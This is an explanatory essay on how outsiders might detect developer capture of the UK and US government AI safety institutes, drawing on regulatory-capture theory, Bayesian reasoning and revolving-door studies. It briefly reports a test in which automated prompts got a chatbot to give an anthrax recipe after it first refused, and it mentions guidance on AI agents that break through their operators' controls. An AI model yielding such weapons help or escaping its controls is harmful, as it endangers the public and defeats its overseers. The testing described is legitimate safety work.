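# Observable signs of developer capture in government AI safety institutes

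## The institutes and what developer capture means

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models, researches ways to make them safer and advises ministers on what it finds. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Most of the models they test belong to a few companies called frontier developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In both countries, developers share unreleased models voluntarily, and no law requires them to. The institutes therefore need the goodwill of the firms they are supposed to scrutinise. Critics fear that this will lead to developer capture, in which an institute comes to act against the public interest because of the influence of the developers it examines.

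### What the institutes do

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, put the British and American bodies in one group with Japan's, which opened in February 2024. All three are technical arms of government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers. Evaluation sits at the centre of their work: staff set a model tasks to find out what it can do, and how it behaves, in areas such as hacking or chemical and biological weapons. Around the testing, the institutes do research, write guidelines and protocols, and carry information between governments, industry and outside scientists. (The European Union's AI Office runs evaluations too, but it also regulates, so Araujo and colleagues treat it as a different kind of body.)

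New York Times reporters watched one such test in London in 2026 for an article carried by The Indian Express. Four experts at the UK institute asked a chatbot in various ways for help with making anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team. This partnership benefits the public, but it is also the reason to ask about capture.

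The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release and briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments. It also funds outside research and studies safeguards, the defences that stop a model from helping people do harm. It says its access to the companies enables it to "support their safety-related decisions".

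The institute cannot compel developers to hand over a model, delay a launch or fix a fault. According to the article in The Indian Express, it has no regulatory power, and its researchers receive no information about how developers trained the leading models. The institute itself claims "privileged access to their development approaches", so either it learns more than the article reports or the phrase means less than it seems to.

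The US centre is no stronger. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". It set up a scheme for early government access to new models, which heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes as voluntary. In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break through their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, beyond any existing legal duties, the agencies only invite companies to tell the centre about such incidents.

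### Names and mandates

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. The New York Times reporters trace its origin to a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of three developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI.

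Its American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called the change a sharp departure from Biden's approach, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's primary role was "more or less the same". FedScoop's view is better supported on the centre's tasks, because it went on evaluating models and had already been the government's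 contact point for industry.

The centre now has a third name on NIST's website, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. By the next day NIST had retitled its general page on AI, first posted in 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and the incident guidance of 16 October also uses it. So CAISI most likely became CAISSI in the two weeks after the order, and because of it. Only the name seems to have changed, since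 the tasks that NIST now lists closely match those that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025.

NIST describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, helping industry write voluntary standards, and looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversary countries' systems. It must also represent the United States abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre therefore has to evaluate American developers' models and also oppose foreign rules that those developers would otherwise have to obey. The UK institute, by contrast, says its purpose is to inform governments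 "so they can keep the public safe".

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971. As *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, established firms win over a regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors and hold up prices. Much of the talk about capture in AI still assumes that firms want this kind of regulation, with large developers asking for licences that small ones could never obtain. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which firms obtain weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and most of the experts were worried about this second case.

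Wei and colleagues define capture as occurring when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest.

Either condition can hold without the other. If an institute tests a model badly because it has too few staff, the public is harmed, but no developer has captured the institute. If a developer persuades an institute to replace a flawed test with a sound one, the developer has exerted influence and the public is better off. Similarly, the three company heads who met Sunak may well have influenced the decision to create an institute, but it would take a separate argument to show that creating it harmed the public. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because companies can give officials technical knowledge and a view of the technology that they would otherwise lack. Most of their interviewees did not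 think that US AI policy was captured in early 2024, though many disliked how much influence industry had. The interviews took place before both renamings of the US centre and covered national policy as a whole, so they don't show whether either institute has been captured.

The public interest is hard to define, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, which makes it a reasonable minimum, but they also named innovation and competitiveness. The choice among these goals matters a good deal when judging the US centre. If it spent a year lobbying against a European safety rule that American developers dislike, it would have fulfilled its mandate but might have undermined harm prevention. The question of capture would then be whether developers helped write the mandate.

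Influence also need not involve a bargain. In cultural capture, officials absorb an industry's outlook because they share its assumptions or background. Wei and colleagues, drawing on 2013 work by the legal scholar James Kwak, list three routes: group identity, networks of relationships, and status. For example, an official who considers herself part of the AI research community, has friends at the developers, and regards their scientists as the best in the field may adopt their view of which risks are serious. Experts raised the status route in seven of the 17 interviews. More raised agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions officials take up (15 interviews), and plain advocacy (13). Cultural capture is the hardest of these to establish, because there is no payment or threat to find and an official who agrees with the industry may do so because the industry is right.

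### Capture of a body that makes no rules

Stigler's regulator could offer companies licences, protected prices and barriers to entry. The institutes can offer none of these. But a company risks less by showing an unreleased model to people who cannot fine it or delay its launch, so an institute that leaves regulation to other agencies may get a closer look than an inspector would. Araujo and colleagues describe relations between the first institutes and industry as productively close, but they also report that some analysts worry this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality.

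*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability has three parts: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. An institute without legal powers can do a great deal to help others observe developers, but hardly anything to help impose consequences. A developer that captured such an institute would therefore gain some control over what governments and the public learn about its models.

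The tests themselves could become lenient without producing false results. If evaluators stopped trying to break a model's safeguards after six hours, when they would have succeeded in eight, their report that the safeguards held would be true but would mislead everyone who relied on it. The Indian Express reported that the UK institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. This is evidence against general leniency there, but it doesn't show how hard the staff tested any particular model.

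Research priorities could also drift towards what developers find convenient. NIST tells the US centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess foreign systems. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the administration's wider habit of treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The assessment NIST features on the centre's page covers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. American developers have no reason to mind that choice, but a government set on beating China would make it without their prompting. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test without the maker's consent.

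An institute's silence is an ambiguous sign of capture. The UK institute publishes some of its research but shares a lot of it only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy is clearly justified for a method of extracting anthrax recipes from a chatbot but not for a finding that would merely embarrass a developer, and outsiders cannot tell which the institute is withholding. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, the centre did ask for public comment on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guidance is about how to measure what a model adds to what a person could do unaided, which is different from publishing test results.

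People other than developers might also put pressure on an institute. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the US centre, according to a report in The Information that CNA relayed in October, and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will now alter or tone down findings in deference to the tech industry; others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. If White House staff suppressed a test result to protect a trade negotiation, that would be political interference. If they did so because a developer had asked them to, it would be indirect developer capture, since Wei and colleagues count White House offices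 among the policymakers whom industry influences directly. A missing report would look the same to the public in both cases.

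## When a public fact counts as evidence of capture

There is no agreed test for capture. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, wrote in ProMarket that society has failed to agree on the measurements and warning signs that would identify it. According to the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, no index compares American agencies by how captured they are. Someone judging an AI safety institute from outside therefore has to decide, before looking at any record, what would prove capture and how much a fact that falls short of proof should change their mind.

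### What a proof would need

Carpenter worked out a demanding standard with David Moss of Harvard Business School. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show:

- what the public interest required, stated definitely enough that an opponent could prove the statement wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
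- deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People who allege capture often don't say what they think the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) points out that the usual definition of capture presupposes some idea of the public interest, so every allegation rests on a difficult judgement about what an uncaptured agency would have done. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from the statutes an agency is supposed to carry out. An institute's published mandate is the nearest substitute, but it's awkward for the US centre, whose mandate includes opposing foreign rules that American developers dislike. A narrower standard fits both institutes better. Under it, an institute should test every developer's models with the same rigour, tell the people who rely on the tests what it found, and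 withhold only what would help someone do harm. This standard is useful because people can dispute it, for example by arguing that keeping quiet about a fault for a month secures better access to the next model and benefits the public overall.

Because capture requires a shift in policy, a policy that favours industry does not by itself show capture. Tai (2019) distinguishes industry influence, which involves a change in policy, from a policy that seems to favour an industry but reflects the public's view. At an institute, the change might be between the draft and published versions of a test report, or between its descriptions of similar faults in one developer's models in two successive years. Without such a comparison, an outsider cannot tell from a mild report whether the developer influenced it.

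The requirement of deliberate action is the hardest to meet. Carpenter and Moss describe an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission regulating the railways would become more inclined with age to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. But Olney was an interested observer making a prediction, and his letter contains no evidence of what the commission did. The same would be true of a leaked email in which a developer's executive predicted that an institute would be easy to work with.

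A benefit to industry is also not enough to show capture. Stigler, the founder of the modern theory, told researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. When the UK institute finds a weakness that developers can then fix, both the developers and everyone else benefit.

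Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct American agency that controlled entry to the airline business, comes closest to meeting the whole standard, but even there they find proof of industry action elusive. They accept that their rule will miss some real capture, because they believe false diagnoses are far more common. Wei and colleagues, whose definition the previous section used, require industry influence but not intent. The difference matters most for cultural capture. An evaluator who goes easy on a developer because she admires its scientists could be captured under Wei and colleagues' definition, but under Carpenter and Moss's she is captured only if the developer set out to cultivate that admiration for its own ends. An outsider can seldom show that such a case meets either definition, but a written request, a contract term or a threat to withdraw a model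 would count as evidence under both.

Capture also comes in degrees. In the book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is strong if B − K − C is less than η, so that the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the arrangement, and weak if the regulation is still worth having despite the loss. If an institute found serious faults in every model it tested but toned down one report in ten to please a developer, its capture would probably be weak. It would be sensible to protect the reports, since closing the institute would make things worse.

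### Exposure and conduct

A reviewer without access to internal files will almost never meet Carpenter and Moss's standard in full. But they can collect indicators, which are facts that are more likely if an institute is captured than if it isn't. These fall into two groups that are relevant to different parts of the standard.

An exposure indicator shows that influence is possible, and sometimes that there is a motive for it. Examples are an evaluator's previous job at a developer, a developer's gift of computing time, or an agreement that lets a company end access at any time. Carpenter and Moss compare such facts to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The police would be right to take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

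A conduct indicator is something the institute did, such as dropping a finding, rewording a conclusion after a developer saw the draft, or testing one company's model for two days and a rival's for two weeks. Conduct bears directly on whether there was a shift but does not establish who caused it, so the most valuable facts connect the institute's conduct to a developer's action, such as an email asking for the rewording.

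Having one indicator of each kind is better than having only one kind, but the link between them still needs evidence. Carpenter and Moss discuss a member of the US Federal Communications Commission who cast pivotal votes in a series of decisions favourable to industry and, just over a year later, left for a senior job at a company the commission regulated. They call capture plausible in this case but say that plausibility is a long way from proof. A reviewer would want to know whether the commissioner had voted the same way before there was any prospect of a job.

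### How far one fact should move a reviewer

Probability theory offers a way to say how strong an indicator is. The reviewer estimates how likely the fact would be at a captured institute and how likely it would be at an independent one, then divides the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

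odds after the fact = odds before the fact × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an institute is captured, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The reviewer then learns that many of its staff used to work for developers, and judges that this would be true of 90% of captured institutes and 80% of independent ones, since both need people who understand the most capable models. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, so the odds rise to 0.28 and the probability rises from 20% to about 22%.

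Suppose instead that they learn the institute dropped a finding at a company's request. They judge that 30% of captured institutes would do this at some point, and 3% of independent ones. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to about 71%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 institutes, 200 would be captured. Of these, 60 would have dropped a finding on request, and 24 of the 800 independent ones would have too. So 60 of the 84 institutes that dropped a finding on request would be captured.

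The staffing fact is weak evidence of capture because it is true of nearly every institute, captured or independent. The dropped finding is strong evidence, even though most captured institutes would never drop one, because independent institutes are much less likely to do so. People tend to consider only how common a fact is among captured institutes, which is why a long list of former employers can seem damning.

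A reviewer who started with a 5% probability of capture would end at about 34% after learning of the dropped finding, and one who started at 50% would end at about 91%. They would still disagree about the institute, but they could agree that the fact multiplies the odds of capture by ten. Arguing about the strength of an indicator is therefore usually more useful than arguing about the verdict. The reviewers would also need to agree on what degree of capture they were estimating, since the formula treats an institute as either captured or not.

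The method also shows that a clean public record is only weak evidence of independence. If the reviewer could read every file and found no such request, the probability of capture would fall from 20% to about 15%. But suppose outsiders hear about only one dropped finding in ten, whichever kind of institute dropped it. Then 97% of captured institutes and 99.7% of independent ones would have a clean public record, and that record would lower the probability only to 19.6%.

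### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a dozen weak indicators works only if each indicator gives the reviewer information that the others don't.

An institute might employ many former developer staff, publish joint papers with developers, and take advice from people with developer ties. If a reviewer judges each of these facts to be twice as likely at a captured institute as at an independent one (the numbers are again invented), multiplying the three ratios gives 8 and raises a 20% starting probability of capture to 67%. But all three facts may follow from the shortage of people outside the companies who know how to test these models. An institute that hires from this small pool will also find its co-authors and advisers there, whether or not it is captured. In that case the second and third facts add almost no evidence, and the probability should be close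 to the 33% that the first gives alone.

The reviewer should compare how likely the joint papers would be at a captured institute and at an independent one, assuming both have this same staff. If the probability is 85% in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the papers should not change the reviewer's estimate. Evidence about conduct needs a similar check, because five news stories about a suppressed report may all go back to one former employee, in which case they count as one piece of testimony.

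Accusations of capture need particular care because people may make them for other reasons. For example, a developer whose model received a harsh report has an obvious reason to say that its rivals control the institute. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues that people who lose a policy fight are more likely than the winners to call the process captured, using data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that allege capture in AI policy when the allegation suits their own interests.

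### Rival explanations

Generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions match what the regulated industry wants. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter argues that few of these researchers could show that capture was the cause. The interests of the industry and the public may coincide, or officials may have good reasons to give weight to some feature of a firm.

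The book's account of American radio is a good example. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found essentially no evidence for this. Every major group, including listeners and the makers of radio sets, had supported the decision.

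A rival explanation lowers the likelihood ratio by making the same fact more likely at an independent institute. In the example above, an independent institute had a 3% chance of dropping a finding at a company's request. That chance might be 15% if developers often point out that a finding would help attackers, and careful institutes often agree. The ratio would then fall from 10 to 2, and the probability of capture would be 33% instead of 71%. Three rival explanations are common with the institutes, and each predicts something a reviewer can look for.

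**Scarce expertise.** Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of a complex industry depend on companies for specialised information. Their decisions can seem to favour the industry even when the regulators are pursuing the public interest, and the result may be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. AI policy seems to fit this model, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said there were few credible leaders in the field without industry ties. If scarcity explains an institute's hiring, we would expect independent testing groups and the developers' critics to recruit from the same companies, and the institute to become less close to those companies as it trains its own people.

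An institute that withholds results for security reasons should hold back methods but still publish how serious the faults were. It should be as discreet about a company that refuses to cooperate as about one that helps, and release more once a fault is fixed.

Conduct that looks like capture by developers may instead reflect control by the government of the day. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people saw the US Minerals Management Service as a typical captured agency. Christopher Carrigan's study, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that some of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that, in enforcement after mining accidents, political appointees affected what the mine safety regulator did, apart from any influence from the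 mining companies. If politics is the cause, an institute's conduct should change when ministers or appointees change, and should follow their priorities even where developers object.

Coglianese adds laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, any of which can lead to a decision that happens to suit a company. These explanations may also be true alongside capture. An institute may hire a developer's staff for the innocent reason that it depends on their knowledge, and that same dependence may let the developer get its way. Evidence that expertise is scarce weakens the inference from staffing to capture, but doesn't show that the institute is independent.

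### Comparisons that separate them

Nobody can observe what an institute would have done without a developer's influence, so the best substitute is a mostly similar case in which the developer had more or less influence.

One option is to compare institutes. The British and American bodies recruit from the same small pool and test many of the same companies' models, so if only one published a certain kind of result, the difference would be hard to explain by scarce expertise alone. But their governments and mandates differ, so it would also be hard to tell whether the cause was capture or politics.

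Comparing one institute over time holds more constant than comparing different institutes. A reviewer could look at how it reported faults before and after it signed an agreement with a developer, or before and after a senior appointment. But several things tend to change at once. In June 2025 the US centre got a new name and a new statement of its tasks on the same day, so any later change in its reports could come from either or from neither.

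Comparing developers is often the most informative of the three. If an institute treats a company that lends it unreleased models more gently than one that doesn't, the difference is hard to attribute to the government of the day or a general habit of secrecy, because both companies are tested under the same government and secrecy rules. The companies have to be well matched, though. The US centre has orders to assess foreign systems, so two American developers with similar models would make a fairer pair than an American and a Chinese one. Even then, the comparison would not reveal an institute that was equally soft on everyone.

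Comparing how an institute treats different companies over time avoids some of these problems. Suppose an institute's language about company A softened in the months after A gave it computing time, while its language about company B stayed the same. A change of minister would probably have affected both, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewer would still have to check whether A's models had simply become safer, and with so few institutes and leading developers, one unusual case could mislead the reviewer. But this would be much better evidence than a count of people's former employers.

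### Two attempts to study capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. They spoke to experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and excluded anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, they first asked what goals regulation should serve and what companies wanted, then gave interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

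The interviews best cover the third element of Carpenter and Moss's standard, which concerns what companies did. Interviewees said that companies had hired former congressional staff as lobbyists, paid for posts in government, and told officials that regulation would make the US lose the race with China. The interviewees disagreed about the public interest, and the interviews could not show that these actions had shifted any particular policy. Most interviewees didn't believe US policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while regulation is still being debated.

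That majority view is only weak evidence that policy was independent. The sample was small and not random, and experts outside the companies would often not have known about any private influence. None of the experts thought companies were then trying to achieve capture through the structure of regulatory institutions, but the US institute was only a few months old. One expert mentioned its parent agency, NIST, which had received many industry comments on its framework for managing AI risks. Wei and colleagues treat this as a possible, limited case of giving officials more information than they can assess.

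In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports.

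The total is hard to interpret because it depends so much on which articles were included. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Birhane and colleagues explain that the hand-picked articles came from a collection of stories chosen for their connection with regulation and capture, so they were almost certain to contain many examples.

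Many of the mechanisms also fall short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One of the most common categories is evasion of law, which includes companies ignoring privacy, copyright or competition rules. But when a company breaks a privacy law, the regulator may be about to fine it. To count the breach as capture, a reviewer would need to know that the regulator chose to ignore it and that the company influenced that choice.

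Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a set of labels, and some of the early disagreement came from simple oversights. Still, an outsider applying the list alone could easily reach a different count.

Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth" of capture, and they urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their coding supports the claim that journalists report many kinds of industry influence, but it can't support a claim about depth.

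The list is more useful as a guide to where to look. Its revolving-door entries cover ten high-profile cases (six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France). In four of them, a US or UK official still held a stake in a company while in office. A reviewer could search an institute's staff records for similar holdings, and would then have to find out whether the official had taken part in any decision about that company.

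## Staff records: hires, secondments, departures and outside interests

Outsiders can learn more about the careers of an institute's senior staff than about most of its work. People list their jobs on professional networking sites, governments announce appointments, and journalists notice when someone moves between a public body and the companies it examines. Staff records also cover secondments, in which one organisation lends an employee to another, and outside interests such as shares. All of these are exposure indicators. Researchers studying other regulators have gone further by matching officials' careers to their decisions, and their results help identify which staff records are worth collecting.

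### What to measure

A reviewer can try to take five measurements:

- the share of senior staff who have worked for a frontier developer;
- the share of leavers who join a developer within a set period, such as two years;
- the gap between a person's last day in one job and first day in the other;
- the shares and other financial interests in developers that staff have declared, and what they did with them;
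- the decisions from which staff recused themselves, meaning that they stepped aside because of an interest.

The rate at which staff leave for industry depends heavily on who is counted. *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, a KFF Health News article, reports that the physicians Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. Twenty-six left the agency, and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies, which is 58% of the leavers but 27% of all the reviewers. The share of leavers is the better figure for comparing the institutes with older agencies, because a body founded in 2023 has had little time to lose people.

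A short gap between leaving the institute and joining a developer suggests that the employee was discussing the new job while still testing that developer's models. A long gap is more reassuring, though the two may still have reached an understanding before the employee left.

Comparing staff members' declared interests with a list of decisions is more useful than looking at recusals alone, because it can reveal someone who held shares in a company and still helped to test its model. If an institute has no recusals on record, its staff may have had no conflicts or may have ignored them.

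Collecting this information takes a lot of work. Jaenecke and Lacy-Nichols (2026), in *Rethinking revolving door research*, reviewed 41 datasets and reports on the revolving door that journalists, campaign groups and government bodies had compiled in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only three scored highly for how easily others could use the data. They also describe an earlier study of American lobbyists in which three research assistants spent most of a year piecing together 1,600 careers. Two-thirds of the lobbyists who had worked in government had failed to report it. Tracking an institute with about 100 technical staff would take far less work, but could easily miss people who keep no public profile.

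*The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, uses the revolving door as an indicator of capture but does not name individuals. It treats capture as a claim about institutions, and a person's move to a company does not show that they behaved improperly. A reviewer of an AI institute could likewise publish percentages for junior staff and name only the people who run the institute.

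### Careers matched to decisions

Bien and Prasad counted moves but didn't test whether the people who moved had been lenient. They wanted to include reviewers who had rejected drugs, but the FDA keeps those documents secret. Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's former principal deputy commissioner, told KFF Health News that so many people check each decision that one reviewer would find it very hard to do something improper unnoticed. To settle the question, a researcher needs many decisions by officials whose names and later employers are known.

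Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found such a record at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office sends each application to a specialist group and assigns it more or less at random to an examiner there, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like.

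The study describes an examiner's treatment of a firm with this equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much protection the examiner grants the firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. Together, η and ε make up the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves, and only η can be related to x. If θ is greater than zero, wanting the job leads to special treatment, which Tabakovic and Wollmann call capture.

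Separating θ from η is the hard part. An examiner who admires a firm's applications might therefore grant more of them and also apply for a job there, which would link grants to later jobs even if θ were zero.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They approved about 75 to 79 of every 100 applications from these firms, compared with an estimated 67 otherwise. The low figure comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how lenient each examiner was in general and how well each firm did with other examiners.

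Several further tests suggest that the prospect of a job caused the favouritism. Examiners can't know which firms will have vacancies, but they often know where they want to live. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

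This is good evidence of a shift in the industry's favour, but it falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard because it doesn't show that the law firms did anything to cause the shift. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit deals, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

The η problem would also be worse at an AI institute, because people who test AI models often have firm opinions about which developers take safety seriously. Patent law firms have well-known reputations, but examiners have little reason to strongly prefer one over another. An evaluator who thinks highly of a company's safety work might write a favorable report and later join the company, even if the hope of a job had no effect on the report.

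*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found similar favouritism among credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Measured against other agencies' ratings, analysts who were about to change jobs inflated their ratings of their future employers, but there was no evidence that they did so for the other firms they covered. The effect was modest, and Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. Where an institute and an independent group have tested the same models, a reviewer could check whether their conclusions diverge most for the company that an evaluator went on to join.

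The prospect of a job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), the economist Elisabeth Kempf studied credit analysts who might move to the investment banks that underwrite the securities they rate. When an analyst's chance of such a move rose by one standard deviation, the accuracy of their ratings improved by 38% to 44%. Kempf also found some evidence of capture. An institute's tests could therefore be very good on average but lenient toward one company, and only a comparison between companies would show it.

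The best-known evidence for the benign view comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those lawyers should have been gentle before leaving if they were trying to please future employers, and tough if they were trying to show off their skill. deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

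Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages on average than their colleagues, but did not differ from them in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of a charge against the chief executive. The clearest results were for those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. However, some measures showed weaker enforcement by lawyers bound for specialist firms if they worked in Washington, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

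However, the study begins only after the SEC has decided to bring a civil case, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached that stage. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departures from the SEC inconclusive.

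It isn't obvious which of these cases an AI institute resembles. Developers employ people to break their own models' safeguards, so an evaluator who breaks them quickly is demonstrating a skill that developers pay for. That should encourage thorough testing. But it gives evaluators no similar reason to publish what they find, and a developer might well prefer to hire a skilled evaluator who is discreet about a model's flaws. If so, the revolving door would harm an institute's reports more than its tests.

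### Why departures tell more than arrivals

An evaluator who used to work for a developer may bring friendships and habits of thought from the company, but it has little left to offer her if she has sold her shares and doesn't intend to go back. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has something to gain from it while she is testing its models. Once she has moved, a reviewer knows which company to look at and which months matter most.

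There is less evidence on arrivals. deHaan and colleagues looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in how their cases turned out. The test used only 195 lawyer-case pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect, and a single result from one agency is limited evidence.

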